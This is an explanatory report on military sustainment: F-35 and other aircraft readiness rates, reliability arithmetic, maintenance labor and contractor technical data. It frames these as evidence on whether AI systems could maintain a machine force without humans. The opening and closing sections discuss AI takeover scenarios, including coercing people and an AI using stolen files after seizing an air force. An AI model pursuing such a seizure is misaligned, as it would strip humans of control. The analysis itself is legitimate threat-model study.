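# Maintenance and readiness of modern and robotic military forces

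## Readiness, maintenance and the question of a force without technicians

The readiness of a military force depends in part on whether its aircraft, ships, vehicles and weapons work when commanders call for them. They work only while people inspect them, repair them and bring them parts and fuel. How long an army of machines could keep working without human repair depends on sustainment. Sustainment means everything that keeps equipment usable after purchase: maintenance, parts, energy, software, technical data and trained people. Official definitions vary slightly. The one in *Tactical Aircraft* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for the US Congress, covers logistics, maintenance, spare parts and the facilities this work needs.

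Whether a force could operate without human technicians matters in the debate on AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems could seize control from humans and hold it by force. AI systems would struggle to keep control if their weapons, power plants and chip factories soon broke down without human workers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when "self-sufficient AI" is likely to exist, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain themselves and grow in number with no human labor. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are now needed to keep the world's AI systems running. She argues that once thousands or hundreds would be enough, a small group of coerced or willing people becomes a serious part of any takeover scenario. Lee doubts that robots will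 soon be as durable as human bodies, or cheap enough to repair. Much of this dispute concerns future technology, but armed forces already know a good deal about keeping complicated machines running.

### From the aircraft to the depot and back

Armed forces sort maintenance by the skill, space and equipment each job needs. *Fleet Readiness Center Western Pacific*, a page from the US Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR), describes three levels. Organizational maintenance is the daily work of the unit that operates the aircraft, such as inspecting, servicing, making small adjustments and replacing components. Intermediate maintenance happens in a workshop at a base or aboard a ship, where sailors repair and test components for the squadrons they support. Depot maintenance needs an industrial plant. When a Navy aircraft reaches a set number of flight hours or calendar days, depot workers take it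 apart, examine and treat its surfaces, repair any defects, reassemble and paint it, and test-fly it.

Under US law, overhauling or rebuilding a part counts as depot maintenance wherever it is done and whoever pays for it (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The term also covers software maintenance. Manufacturers repair many components themselves and often own the technical data that anyone else would need to repair them.

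A single part of the F-35, the newest American fighter, can show how the levels fit together. Marine Corps Times' *GAO blasts contractor-led F-35 maintenance as costly, slow* (2023) reports trouble with the sensor of the distributed aperture system, which gives the pilot a view all around the aircraft. When one of these sensors fails, mechanics at the squadron trace the fault, take the sensor out, fit a spare and test the result. If the base has a spare on the shelf, the aircraft is out of use only while they do this work. Otherwise it stands idle until a spare arrives.

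As of February 2023 the F-35 had no intermediate level of maintenance, so a squadron sent a failed component, such as a sensor, to a military depot or to its manufacturer. GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) describes a repair cycle in which supply staff receive the part, send it to the repair shop, wait for it to be repaired and then declare it ready for issue. The cycle time also includes shipping, paperwork and any wait for repair materials. It averaged 141 days for F-35 components, against a goal of 60 to 90. The Defense Department was sending 73% of components back to the manufacturers because it was years late in equipping its own depots to repair them.

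The repaired sensor joins a stock of spares that all F-35 operators share, as GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) explains, and goes into whichever aircraft needs one next. If the stock is large enough, a slow repair therefore does not ground an aircraft by itself. The *Operational Suitability Evaluation Handbook* (2022), from the US Navy's test organization, OPTEVFOR, explains that the longer the depot takes, the more spares the fleet may have to hold.

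Mechanics, storekeepers, drivers, depot workers and the manufacturer's engineers may all work on this one repair. A force without human technicians would need a substitute for each of them, and a robot that could swap the sensor at the aircraft would handle only the first step.

### Failures, repairs and waiting

Mean time between failures is the average operating time from one failure to the next: total operating hours divided by the number of failures. OPTEVFOR applies the idea chiefly to failures that stop the equipment from doing something essential to its mission. In one of its examples a system runs for 500 hours and fails 20 times, which makes an average of 25 hours between failures. That sounds ample for a 10-hour mission, but failures do not come at even intervals. If they come at random, at a constant average rate, the chance of completing a mission of length *t* without one is

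R = e^(−t / mean time between failures)

For a 10-hour mission and an average of 25 hours, R is 0.67. One mission in three would suffer a failure.

Most machines also contain many parts that must all work at once. OPTEVFOR gives the example of three components whose chances of lasting through a mission are 0.80, 0.87 and 0.60. If the machine needs all three, its chance is their product, 0.42. If any one of them is enough, the machine fails only when all three do, and its chance rises to 0.99. Designers can therefore make a machine more reliable by duplicating parts, which adds some weight and expense, but without repair each failure permanently removes a duplicate.

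Availability brings repair into the picture. It is the share of time that a machine is usable:

availability = uptime / (uptime + downtime)

A machine that runs for 50 hours before failing and takes mechanics 10 hours to fix has an availability of 50 / (50 + 10), or 83%. If the mechanics must also wait 40 hours for a part, availability drops to 50 / (50 + 50), or 50%, even though the machine is just as reliable and the repair itself still takes 10 hours.

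A fuller sample in the Navy handbook follows the same pattern. Over about six weeks, a system runs for 1,034 hours, fails 31 times and is out of use for 156 hours, for an availability of 87%. Repair work takes only about 20 of the 156 hours. Waiting for parts or outside help takes 129, although only six of the failures involve such a wait. Counting only repair time as downtime would raise availability to 98%. Engineers call this measure inherent availability, and OPTEVFOR considers it a poor guide to the combat potential of most systems because it does not reflect how long support takes to arrive.

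Calculating availability from averages gives the wrong result for the same sample. The system ran for an average of 33.4 hours between failures, repairs averaged 0.7 hours, and the six waits averaged 21.4 hours. Putting those three numbers in the formula gives an availability of 60% instead of 87%, because it adds a long wait to every failure when only six had one. Availability also depends on which hours testers count as uptime. For a computer network that is nearly always in use, Navy testers include the hours when it is switched off but in working order. For aircraft and ships' engines, they leave such hours out. Two availability figures are comparable only if testers counted the same kinds of hours for both.

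Military aircraft can be fit for some of their missions but not others, so the US services report two rates. The mission capable rate is the share of time that aircraft held by units can fly and perform at least one of their missions. The full mission capable rate is the share of time that they can perform all of them. According to GAO, the two rates for the American F-35 fleet in fiscal year 2025 were 44% and 25%. Neither rate counts aircraft at a depot for major work. For the remaining aircraft, GAO separates time lost to maintenance from time lost to waiting for supplies, much like the 10 hours and the 40 hours in the example above.

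### Reliability, maintainability, supportability and survivability

Four properties of a machine are easy to confuse, because a weakness in any of them leaves a commander with fewer working machines. Reliability concerns how often the machine fails. In *Availability*, a short NASA paper, Adams defines it as the probability that an item will do its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Maintainability concerns how fast people can fix the machine, and Adams defines it as the probability of restoring a failed item within a given time. It depends on the design, including whether a mechanic can reach the part and whether built-in tests find the fault, and also on tools, manuals and training. Supportability concerns whether the parts and people are at hand. In the example of the machine that ran for 50 hours, the 50 hours reflect its reliability, the 10 hours its maintainability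 and the 40 hours its supportability.

OPTEVFOR pictures these three as the legs of a stool, with availability as the seat. Survivability, or whether the enemy destroys the machine, is a separate matter. Navy testers do not count a breakdown against reliability if it came from misuse or from conditions the machine was not designed for. Losing a drone to enemy fire is not evidence of unreliability either, since a better motor would not have saved it. Such losses also do not lower the usual readiness rates, because a destroyed aircraft no longer belongs to any unit. An air force could lose half its fleet in battle and still report the same mission capable rate for the rest. Damage short of destruction does show up, as extra work for the mechanics.

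The balance between the properties varies with the type of equipment. A missile or torpedo is used once and not recovered for repair, and OPTEVFOR measures the availability of such weapons before launch and their reliability afterward. A force of expendable machines would need fewer mechanics but a constant supply of replacements. By contrast, a machine that rarely fails can get by with weak maintenance and a limited supply of parts, according to the Navy handbook.

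Availability is of little use for judging how reliable machines would need to be if nobody could repair them, because the first serious failure would put a machine out of service permanently. The more useful measure is the number of machines that have not yet failed, which can be calculated with the formula for completing a mission by treating the whole period as a single mission. Of 1,000 machines that average 50 hours between failures, about 370 would still be working after 50 hours of operation, 135 after 100 hours and 18 after 200.

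| Pattern of use, with no repairs | Average time between failures needed for half the machines to last |
|---|---|
| Running without a break for a month | about 1,040 hours |
| Running without a break for a year | about 12,600 hours |
| Running two hours a day for a year | about 1,050 hours |

A robotic force that spent most of its time parked could last far longer without technicians than one that patrolled around the clock, although idle machines also corrode and their batteries age.

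Real fleets can do better or worse than this arithmetic predicts. The formula holds only if every machine fails at the same constant rate. In another of OPTEVFOR's samples, individual aircraft average from about 6 to about 50 flight hours between failures, so the formula does not apply to them, according to the handbook. Neglect would also make things worse over time, since mechanics inspect and lubricate parts before they fail. On the other hand, a machine stopped by one bad component still contains many good ones that could keep others running, but some person or machine would have to do the repair work of removing them and fitting them elsewhere.

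## Mission capable rates and what they show

On an ordinary day, a large share of air forces' aircraft cannot fly a mission, despite mechanics, depots and stocks of spare parts. The United States publishes detailed records of this, partly because Congress has ordered GAO to review F-35 sustainment every year.

### The F-35 fleet since 2021

GAO counted about 450 American F-35s in fiscal year 2021 and more than 800 in fiscal 2025. Over those years the mission capable rate fell from 67% to 44% and the full mission capable rate from 38% to 25%. Multiplying the mission capable rates by the fleet sizes gives about 300 mission capable jets in 2021 and 350 in 2025, a gain of only about 50 while the services added about 350 jets. Both estimates of mission capable jets are somewhat too high because the rates leave out aircraft at depots.

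Most of the decline came in two steps, nine points in 2022 and ten in 2025. Most of it also came from the Air Force's F-35A, the version that uses ordinary runways. The F-35B can land vertically, and the F-35C flies from aircraft carriers.

| Version and service | Mission capable, 2021 | Mission capable, 2025 | Service's minimum target, 2025 | Full mission capable, 2021 | Full mission capable, 2025 |
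|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35A, Air Force | 68.8% | 38.6% | 70% | 50.0% | 28.5% |
| F-35B, Marine Corps | 66.3% | 53.9% | 75% | 19.4% | 16.2% |
| F-35C, Marine Corps | 66.3% | 64.2% | 75% | 16.8% | 22.0% |
| F-35C, Navy | 53.1% | 54.2% | 72% | 6.8% | 15.3% |

In 2025 the F-35A had the lowest mission capable rate of the three versions but the highest full mission capable rate. About three-quarters of the F-35As that could fly at least one of their missions could fly all of them, compared with fewer than a third of the F-35Bs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* (2026) describes the F-35A as the readiest of the three, which is true only of the full mission capable rate.

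Air Force officials gave GAO three reasons for the drop in 2025: software delays on new jets, scarce parts, and corrosion inspection and repair. The newest F-35s carry upgraded computers, known as Technology Refresh 3, whose software was late, a problem that has little to do with wear. The government refused deliveries for about a year, then accepted jets with interim software that at first allowed only basic training flights. As of June 2026, those jets still could not fly in combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

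Every such jet enters the calculation as soon as a service accepts it. If an air force has 400 older jets, half of them mission capable, and accepts 100 new ones that cannot yet fly a mission, its rate drops from 50% to 40% even though no older jet has deteriorated. GAO does not divide the actual decline among the three causes, so the share that reflects failing or unsupported aircraft is uncertain.

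F-35 program officials gave GAO a simpler explanation for the longer decline: the services had bought aircraft before they had enough parts and repair capacity to support them. Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, who runs the program, told the Senate that its support system was meant for 700 to 800 aircraft worldwide and that governments had accepted more than 1,300 (*Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello*, 2026). The program's recovery plan aims for a mission capable rate of 80% by 2030.

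### Two averages for one air force

Two analyses of the whole US Air Force in fiscal 2024 gave different average mission capable rates from the same kind of data. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Mission Capability Rates Reach Lowest Levels in Years* gives 67%, an average of the rates for each aircraft type in which every type counts equally. Defense News, in an analysis that Air Force Times also published, calculated 62% by weighting each type by the number of aircraft the service had.

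For example, an air force might have 10 transports that are always ready and 490 fighters that are ready half the time. The average of the two types' rates is 75%, but only 255 of the 500 aircraft, or 51%, can fly a mission. In the real data, four types had rates of 100%, including the C-21, a small passenger jet. The F-35A, one of the largest fleets, was at 51.5%, and the F-16C was at 64%.

The magazine thought weighting might raise the average, because many of the worst fleets are small, but Defense News found that it lowered the average by about five points. The weighted figure is the better guide to how many aircraft can fly.

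Both analyses describe a decline. The magazine's average was 71% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, and its 2024 figure was the lowest in its data. Air Force Times puts the rate at nearly 78% in 2012. The F-35A's rate fell a further 13 points in fiscal 2025. Because the service has more than 500 F-35As among roughly 5,000 aircraft, that drop alone would lower the weighted average by a little over one point.

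### Tankers, helicopters, ships and vehicles

Mission capable rates are also low for aircraft other than stealth fighters. The rate for the KC-46, the Air Force's newest aerial refueling tanker, fell from 71% in 2021 to 61% in 2024. All the service's tankers had rates between 60% and 70%, including the KC-135, which was already flying during the Vietnam War.

Age does matter for some aircraft. The mission capable rate of the B-52 bomber, in service since the early 1960s, fell from 59% to 54% between 2021 and 2024. Some companies that made its parts no longer exist, so the Air Force must find new suppliers, make parts itself or cannibalize other B-52s, according to Air Force Times. In September 2026 the Air Force began a campaign to get more B-52 and B-1 bombers working by speeding up parts deliveries and depot work (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force launches B-52, B-1 readiness campaign*). Old aircraft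 can still have high rates if parts and support remain available. Several reconnaissance and weather aircraft from the same aging family as the KC-135 had rates of 76% to 87% in fiscal 2023, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

The CV-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane, had a mission capable rate of 30% in 2024, the lowest of any Air Force type that the service was not retiring. The service had grounded it for much of the year after a fatal crash. A safety order can therefore push the rate well below the share of aircraft in working order.

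The Army's CH-47F Chinook helicopter missed its mission capable goal in every year from 2015 to 2024. Program officials blamed a shortage of depot workers, according to *Military Readiness*, a GAO director's testimony to the Senate (Maurer, 2026). The C-130J transport met its goal in one of those ten years. *U.S. Military Services Confront Worsening Aircraft Readiness Rates* (Everstine) reports that only one American military aircraft type, an aging Bell helicopter that the Air Force will soon retire, exceeded its goals in most of those years.

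Warships and army vehicles have also generally missed their availability goals, Maurer told the Senate. In GAO's survey of Navy ships, 63% of executive officers, who are second in command, said it was at least moderately difficult to complete repairs at sea with the sailors assigned to their ship. Ships also spend long planned periods out of use. The Atlantic Council's *Tracking US military assets* estimates that the Navy's main class of destroyer spends about nine years of a 35-year life in maintenance.

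In May 2023, Maurer told Congress that readiness had improved since 2017 in the ground forces of the Army and Marine Corps but had declined at sea, in the air and in space, Army Technology reported. His comparison covers whole forces, including their people, so it does not provide a percentage for vehicles to compare with the aircraft rates.

### A younger fighter fleet with lower availability

New aircraft may not reverse the decline. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes federal programs for Congress, expects American fighters to become less available by 2040 even though the fleet as a whole will be younger. CBO's *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military's Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040* (2026) projects that the combined fighter fleet of the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps will grow from about 3,300 aircraft in 2025 to about 3,600 in 2040. The average age of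 Air Force fighters will fall from 28 years to 21 over that period, while the average for Navy and Marine Corps fighters will rise from 15 to 17.

CBO projects that, despite the younger fleet, an Air Force fighter will be available 45% of the time in 2040, and a Navy or Marine Corps fighter 35%. That would leave about 1,500 usable fighters out of 3,600. These percentages refer to the whole fleet, so they cannot be compared directly with mission capable rates.

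The projection follows from a change in the mix of aircraft. Stealthy fighters made up 27% of the fleet in 2025 and will make up more than 60% in 2040. Today's stealthy fighters, the F-22 and F-35, have been harder to maintain than other fighters of the same age. CBO also assumes that each type's availability will keep declining with age as it has so far. The newer F-16s, for example, were available 54% of the time in their 35th year, after an average decline of 1.6% a year. At that rate, their availability would be 44% in their 48th year, which will be the average age of the F-16 fleet in 2040.

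CBO bases its projection on past experience, which for stealthy fighters comes mostly from the F-35 and F-22. It assumes that two fighters not yet in service, the Air Force's F-47 and the Navy's F/A-XX, will have availability like that of the F-22 and the F-35C. The projection would be too low if the new designs were more reliable than that, or if planned upgrades to the F-35's engine and cooling system succeeded. It also leaves out losses in combat and accidents.

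### What the rate leaves out

The mission capable rate leaves out aircraft at depots, so it can make a fleet look healthier than it is. Air Force Times reports that General David Allvin, then the head of the Air Force, used aircraft availability instead when he warned about the condition of the fleet in 2025. His chart showed availability falling from 73% in 1994 to 54% in 2024, while the average age of the aircraft rose from about 17 years to nearly 32. If the 54% and the weighted mission capable rate of 62% cover the same fleet, about one aircraft in eight was at a depot or otherwise away from its unit. On that assumption, about 2,300 of the Air Force's 5,025 aircraft were out of use, rather than the 1,900 that Defense News calculated from the mission capable rate.

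An aircraft counts as mission capable if it can perform at least one of its missions, which for the F-35A include fighting other aircraft, attacking ground targets, electronic warfare and collecting data. A jet that could collect data but not drop a bomb might therefore still count. The full mission capable rate can understate readiness, since it may exclude a jet that is ready to bomb because of a problem with equipment that its next mission does not require. The share of F-35s ready for any particular mission in 2025 was probably between 25% and 44%.

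Members of Congress can mix up the two rates. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly contrasted GAO's full mission capable rate of 25% with a figure of 56% from the F-35 program office. Masiello replied that 56% was the mission capable rate. That is 12 points above GAO's mission capable rate for fiscal 2025, which suggests that the office was counting a different period or a different set of aircraft. Masiello also confirmed that the Marine Corps had accepted six F-35s without radars, and agreed that they should not count as fully mission capable.

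A rate can also rise without any improvement in the aircraft. In fiscal 2024 the rate for the F-15C fighter rose from 33% to 53% as the Air Force retired its oldest and worst-performing jets. The Air Force has also changed how it calculates the rate. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the formula now accounts for trained crews, maintenance staff and spares, in ways that vary by aircraft type. Small differences between years may therefore reflect a change in method.

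Payments tied to mission capable rates have given people a reason to dispute how the rates are calculated. Between 2020 and 2023, the F-35 program office paid the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, more when the full mission capable rate reached certain thresholds. The contract allowed both sides to adjust the rate for problems outside the company's control, such as maintenance that a service had put off. GAO found that adjustments moved the rate to a higher payment threshold in 19 of 39 performance periods. Lockheed Martin earned more than $55 million in these fees, but would have earned about $30 million on the unadjusted rates. GAO considered the individual adjustments valid under the contract, but the actual rates had improved little, if at all. An adjusted rate may be a fair basis for paying a company, but it doesn't show how many aircraft a commander can use.

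### How deployed jets reach 90%

A fleet average also hides large differences between units. The Air Force gives squadrons that are deployed or about to deploy priority for parts and support. Aviation Today (2022) reported that F-35 detachments near potential conflicts had rates above 80%, and those in Europe above 87%, when the overall rate was around 60%. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Deployed F-35s Raise Mission-Capable Rates, Help Form New Logistics System*, the Air Force general in charge of integrating the F-35 says that one squadron's F-35As began an earlier six-month deployment to the United Arab Emirates with a rate of 70% and finished above 90%, after 1,300 combat sorties.

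Giving some units priority leaves fewer working jets for others. With 800 jets and a mission capable rate of 44%, the American F-35 fleet has about 350 that can fly a mission. If 50 jets deploy and 90% of them work, 45 of those 350 are deployed, and the rate among the remaining 750 jets is about 41%. If 200 deploy with 90% working, the rate among the rest drops to about 29%. If about 390 deploy, the deployed force would have every working F-35. These figures assume that the total number of working jets stays the same. Better support could raise it, while hard flying and slow deliveries of parts could reduce it.

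Lieutenant General Derek France, who commanded the US air forces in the Middle East, told reporters that parts could take a while to arrive even for units with top priority, and that heat and sand wore on the aircraft. His command planned for periods of intense flying followed by quieter ones in which mechanics could restore the jets. A mission capable rate from a period of intense flying may be impossible to sustain without the quieter periods.

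### The F-35 in Operation Epic Fury

The F-35's recent combat record is the strongest reason to doubt that low rates mean much in war. Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, began on February 28, 2026 and lasted 40 days, according to the military news site SOFX. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the United States assembled nearly 300 fighters and 20 bombers for the campaign and quickly gained control of the air. The F-35 took part months after the fiscal year in which its fleet averaged 44%.

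Masiello cited the operation in a statement to the Senate as evidence of the aircraft's maturity and combat performance. Ceder (2026) reports in *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say* that senior Air Force officials also praised the F-35's part in combat. These officials had an interest in defending the aircraft, and Masiello's statement gives no mission capable rate for the jets involved. Still, the campaign's success is good evidence that enough of the jets worked.

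By the start of March, the United States had gathered about 30 Air Force F-35s and a squadron of Marine Corps F-35Cs in the region, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Weapons of ‘Epic Fury’*. The Air Force had more than 500 F-35As. Even at the 2025 mission capable rate of 39%, about 190 of those in its units could fly a mission, so the 30 Air Force jets were roughly one in six of the working aircraft.

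Douglas Birkey, director of the Mitchell Institute, an air power research group, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-35s in Epic Fury had good supplies of parts and experienced mechanics, and that they proved what the jet can do with proper support. Birkey added that the same effort strained the rest of the fleet and could lower overall rates in 2026. Concentrating support on the fighting units can therefore contribute to both combat success and a low fleet rate.

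Small fleets have less room for this. The Atlantic Council estimated that 60% of mission capable B-1 bombers were flying strikes in Epic Fury, which left only 40% for any other war. The B-1's mission capable rate was 47% in fiscal 2023. If it was still near that level, fewer than a third of the B-1s in units were flying the strikes. The Atlantic Council also estimated that about a third of the available destroyers of the Navy's main class were in the operation.

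A low rate also weakens a force before a war begins, because pilots need aircraft to train in. Units in the United States are more likely to run short of working jets when deployed units get priority. The T-6, which most student pilots fly, had a mission capable rate of 53% in fiscal 2024, and the Air Force has named poor rates among its trainers as one reason for producing too few pilots. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force fighter pilots fall below sortie minimum*, reports a Mitchell Institute expert's estimate that fighter pilots were flying one sortie a month. They need about nine a month to qualify as ready for combat. Too few working aircraft may not be the only cause, but the shortage limits how many of the missed flights a squadron can make up.

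A mission capable rate of 44% limits how many aircraft a force can send at once, how many it can keep in reserve and how well it can train the crews left at home. It does not mean that the force cannot fight, or that 56% of the jets it sends will fail. These limits would matter much more in a long war that required most of the fleet than they did in 40 days against Iran.

The high rates of deployed squadrons are little evidence that a force without technicians could stay ready, because those squadrons had more human support than the rest of the fleet. The low average rates also do not show how quickly such a force would fail, because frequent failures with quick repairs could produce the same rate as rare failures with long waits for parts. If repair stopped, a fleet with frequent failures would run down much faster.

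## The human labor behind each hour of operation

Readiness rates describe the state of the aircraft, not how much human work keeps them in that state. The usual measure of the work is maintenance hours per flight hour, meaning the hours of human maintenance work recorded for each hour flown:

maintenance hours per flight hour = recorded hours of maintenance work / hours flown

The ratio of maintenance labor to operating hours shows how much work an aircraft takes, but it is a poor guide to how long the aircraft is out of use. If three mechanics change a pump together in two hours, they add six hours to the labor total. One mechanic doing the job alone in six hours would add the same amount, but the aircraft would be out of use for three times as long.

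The ratio also covers only part of the labor. The recorded hours normally come from mechanics at the aircraft or in a nearby workshop, though some programs may add depot work. The ratio generally omits the work of the storekeepers who find the parts, the manufacturer's engineers who answer questions, the programmers who update the software and the instructors who train the mechanics.

Costs give a rough sense of how much labor the ratio omits. Aviation Week's *How A $2,852 Sum Threatens Lockheed’s F-35A Cost-Saving Plan*, from mid-2021, put the cost of an F-35A flight hour at about $33,000 in 2012 dollars. Some months later, the F-35A's reported labor was 4.79 hours per flight hour. At $100 an hour, that labor would cost about $480, or 1.5% of the total. Fuel and parts account for much of the rest, but so do the wages of people whose hours the ratio omits.

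Comparisons between aircraft need care for the same reason. A ratio that includes depot work will be higher than one that covers only the squadron, even if the two aircraft need the same amount of maintenance. Sortie length also affects the ratio. A fighter flying one-hour sorties lands ten times in the ten hours a bomber may spend on one mission, and each landing wears the tires and brakes and requires another inspection. The three versions of the F-35 make a fairer comparison than most, because one program office reports on all of them.

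### Low recorded labor on jets that cannot fly

In January 2022 Defense Daily published the program office's figures for the three versions. All three were well below the required maximum of nine maintenance hours per flight hour.

| Version and service | Maintenance hours per flight hour, November 2018 | Maintenance hours per flight hour, January 2022 | Mission capable rate, latest available in January 2022 |
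|---|---|---|---|
| F-35A, Air Force | 6.01 | 4.79 | 59% |
| F-35B, Marine Corps | 8.23 | 7.48 | 59% |
| F-35C, Navy | 7.81 | 7.55 | 54% |

The program office did not explain how the jets could need so little work when four in ten could not fly a mission. (The rates for the F-35A and F-35B are below GAO's averages for fiscal 2021, so they probably cover a different period.)

Suppose an F-35A flies 200 hours a year. At 4.79 labor hours per flight hour, it needs 958 hours of labor. Mechanics working in groups of three would finish that in about 320 hours. A jet with a mission capable rate of 59% is out of action for about 3,600 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so hands-on work would fill less than a tenth of that time.

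Waiting for parts takes up more of the 3,600 hours. Defense Daily reported that a lack of parts was keeping 17% to 18% of F-35s from flying, against a permitted maximum of 10%. If that figure and the 59% cover the same period, waiting for parts accounts for roughly 1,500 hours. That leaves about 2,000 hours, more than six times as long as the mechanics spend at the jet. During the remainder, the jet may be waiting for the next shift, for a specialist who is busy elsewhere, or for an engineer's instructions.

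A jet in maintenance is sometimes only waiting for adhesive to cure. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a fiscal 2022 report from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), lists stealth coating repairs and adhesive curing time among the common processes that keep jets in maintenance. An adhesive that needs a day to cure adds 24 hours of downtime but almost no labor.

According to the same report, by April 2022 all three versions of the F-35 were flying long enough between maintenance events to meet their requirements, 2 hours for the F-35A and 1.5 for the others. None met the limits on repair time. Repairs were supposed to average no more than 2.5 hours on the F-35A and F-35C and 3 on the F-35B, with 4 to 4.5 hours allowed for critical failures. The F-35A and F-35B also had critical failures too often.

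Jets that never fly can drop out of the ratio of maintenance hours to flight hours. If a squadron has ten jets that each fly 200 hours a year and need 4.79 hours of work per flight hour, its ratio is 4.79. If four of them lose their engines and stand untouched all year, the ratio is still 4.79, because those four add no maintenance hours or flight hours. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in September 2021, when problems with engines, their parts or fuel systems grounded 46 to 48 of the 297 F-35As in the Air Force's main fighter command. Defense Daily reports that some squadrons also used to disguise long groundings by flying a grounded jet briefly just before a month had passed, to keep it off a list of aircraft needing special attention.

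Defense Daily suggested that the F-35's ratio might be artificially low if the program counts only work at bases or if the jets are flying less. The first explanation is plausible and would account for much of the low ratio. Flying less, however, could raise the ratio, because some inspections are due by the calendar whether a jet flies or not. If a jet needs 300 hours of such work a year plus 3 hours for each hour flown, its ratio is 4.5 when it flies 200 hours a year and 6 when it flies 100.

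### From hours to people

The ratio also gives a poor estimate of how many mechanics a squadron needs. At 4.79 hours per flight hour, 24 F-35As flying 200 hours a year each would need about 23,000 hours of recorded work. If each technician is on duty for 2,000 hours a year and spends half of them on repairs and the rest on training, military duties and waiting, 23 technicians could do all the work, or about one per jet. Even at the program's limit of nine hours per flight hour, 43 would be enough.

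According to Aviation Week, the Air Force assigned 12 maintainers to each F-35A in 2021, or 288 for 24 jets. If they shared the recorded work equally, each would do 80 hours of it a year, about two weeks' worth. Mechanics on a fighter base work during the rest of the year too, so either the ratio misses most of what they do or the squadron needs them for reasons other than the average workload, and probably both are true.

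Specialties and shifts account for part of the gap. An engine mechanic usually cannot take over from someone who repairs radars, loads weapons or restores stealth coatings. Suppose a squadron needs three people in each of eight specialties on each of two shifts, and a quarter of its staff are away at any time on leave or courses. It must employ 64 people, even in a week when nothing breaks. Lockheed Martin proposed to cut the number of maintainers per F-35A from 12 to nine by training each of them on more systems. The F-35A might then have needed its own training and career paths, so the Air Force would have had to weigh the reduction in staff against keeping a common pool of fighter mechanics.

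War accounts for another part, because an air force cannot wait until a war starts to hire and train the people it will need. If each of the 24 jets flew four hours a day, the recorded work would come to about 460 labor hours a day. If each mechanic did six productive hours of work a day, the squadron would need 77 mechanics at work every day and more to cover days off. It would also need people to fuel, arm, tow and launch the jets, tasks that may not appear in the maintenance record.

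Mechanics' experience matters as much as their number. New mechanics need supervision, and a second person must often inspect critical work. Recruits cannot replace a lost inspector if only an inspector can release the aircraft. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2022), a review of 49 types of military aircraft, lists a shortage of trained maintenance personnel among the problems that program officials blamed for low readiness.

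Some of these reasons would not apply to machines. A robot mechanic would not need sleep or leave, and because robots could run copies of one program, each could work in every specialty. If robots could do the physical work, a squadron might need far fewer than 12 mechanics per jet, although the robots would need maintenance too.

### The anatomy of a repair

When a jet lands with a warning of low hydraulic pressure, the ground crew first inspects it for fluid on the skin, loose fasteners, cracks and worn hoses. Much of this work requires judgment. A mechanic has to decide whether a mark is a scratch or the start of a crack, and may feel for looseness in a joint that looks sound.

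The mechanic then has to find the fault. A worn pump, a leak, a bad sensor or a damaged wire could all produce the same warning. Built-in tests help narrow down the cause, but the mechanic may still have to measure pressures, check connectors and ask the pilot when the warning appeared. If the mechanic guesses wrong, a good part gets replaced and the fault comes back on the next flight.

Software can slow this stage down. F-35 squadrons manage maintenance, parts and training through a system called ALIS, which the program is replacing. In its fiscal 2019 report, DOT&E found that defects in ALIS were delaying troubleshooting and the return of broken jets to service. Three years later, DOT&E reported that ALIS still could not automatically log when a pilot had to reset the jet's mission systems in flight. Pilots could write down the resets but rarely did because the process was cumbersome,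 and only the contractor's field engineers had tools that could find them in the data. A squadron mechanic looking for an intermittent fault could therefore lack one of the best clues.

If the pump is faulty, the mechanic has to reach it. This can take longer than replacing it, since other components may be in the way and a stealthy aircraft has sealants and coatings over some of its panels. Replacing the pump depends on touch, because the mechanic may be working in a narrow space and has to start a thread without crossing it and tighten a fitting enough to seal but not enough to crack. The mechanic then adjusts the system, for example by bleeding trapped air from the hydraulic lines.

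The crew then runs the system under pressure and watches for leaks. If it passes, someone with the right qualification signs the record and releases the jet to fly. This step depends more on authority than on skill, so a mechanic who is certain that the repair is good may still have no right to release the aircraft.

About 1,000 of the F-35's 50,000 parts have also required an electronic log of their history and remaining life before anyone may install them, Defense Daily reports. A part in perfect condition can be unusable because its log is missing or wrong. The share of these parts that met the standard for being ready to install rose from 68% in September 2020 to 85% by November 2021. The Pentagon's inspector general estimated in 2019 that the department had spent up to $303 million since 2015 on labor to deal with parts that were not ready.

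A force run by AI could do without the signatures, but it would still need the checks they record. A second inspector may notice a tool left in an engine intake, and a log of hours used shows when a part that looks new is close to failure. The need for these checks does not settle how much of the manual work robots could take over.

### Technical data and the manufacturer

A skilled mechanic with the right tools may still be unable to make a repair. GAO has found that military maintainers could not repair some corrosion on the F-35 without contractors. Removing corrosion can mean removing metal, and the mechanic must know how thin the part can safely become. That limit depends on the loads the designers expected the part to bear, which nobody can work out by looking at it.

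Technical data includes drawings, tolerances, test procedures, fault codes and the software that reads them. GAO lists access to technical data among the challenges facing the aircraft it reviewed in 2022. By the time of Defense Daily's article, the Pentagon had received a proposal to buy some of Lockheed Martin's data on F-35 parts. The purchase would have helped the services take over more of the aircraft's support.

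According to GovCon Wire's *Air Force Lays Out Priorities With Expected FY 2027 Budget Boost*, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, General John Lamontagne, wants contracts to include a right to repair. The service has the data for many of its older aircraft, so its own technicians can isolate and troubleshoot faults. For other systems, the service has to pay for repairs because its contracts protect the manufacturer's intellectual property.

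This dependence on contractors is both legal and practical. A contract would not stop an AI system that had seized an air force from using stolen files, but those files would not provide the test benches, special tools or replacement parts, and some of what contractors know may not be recorded in any file. Losing foreign contractors can be serious, as it was for Afghanistan's air force after 2021.

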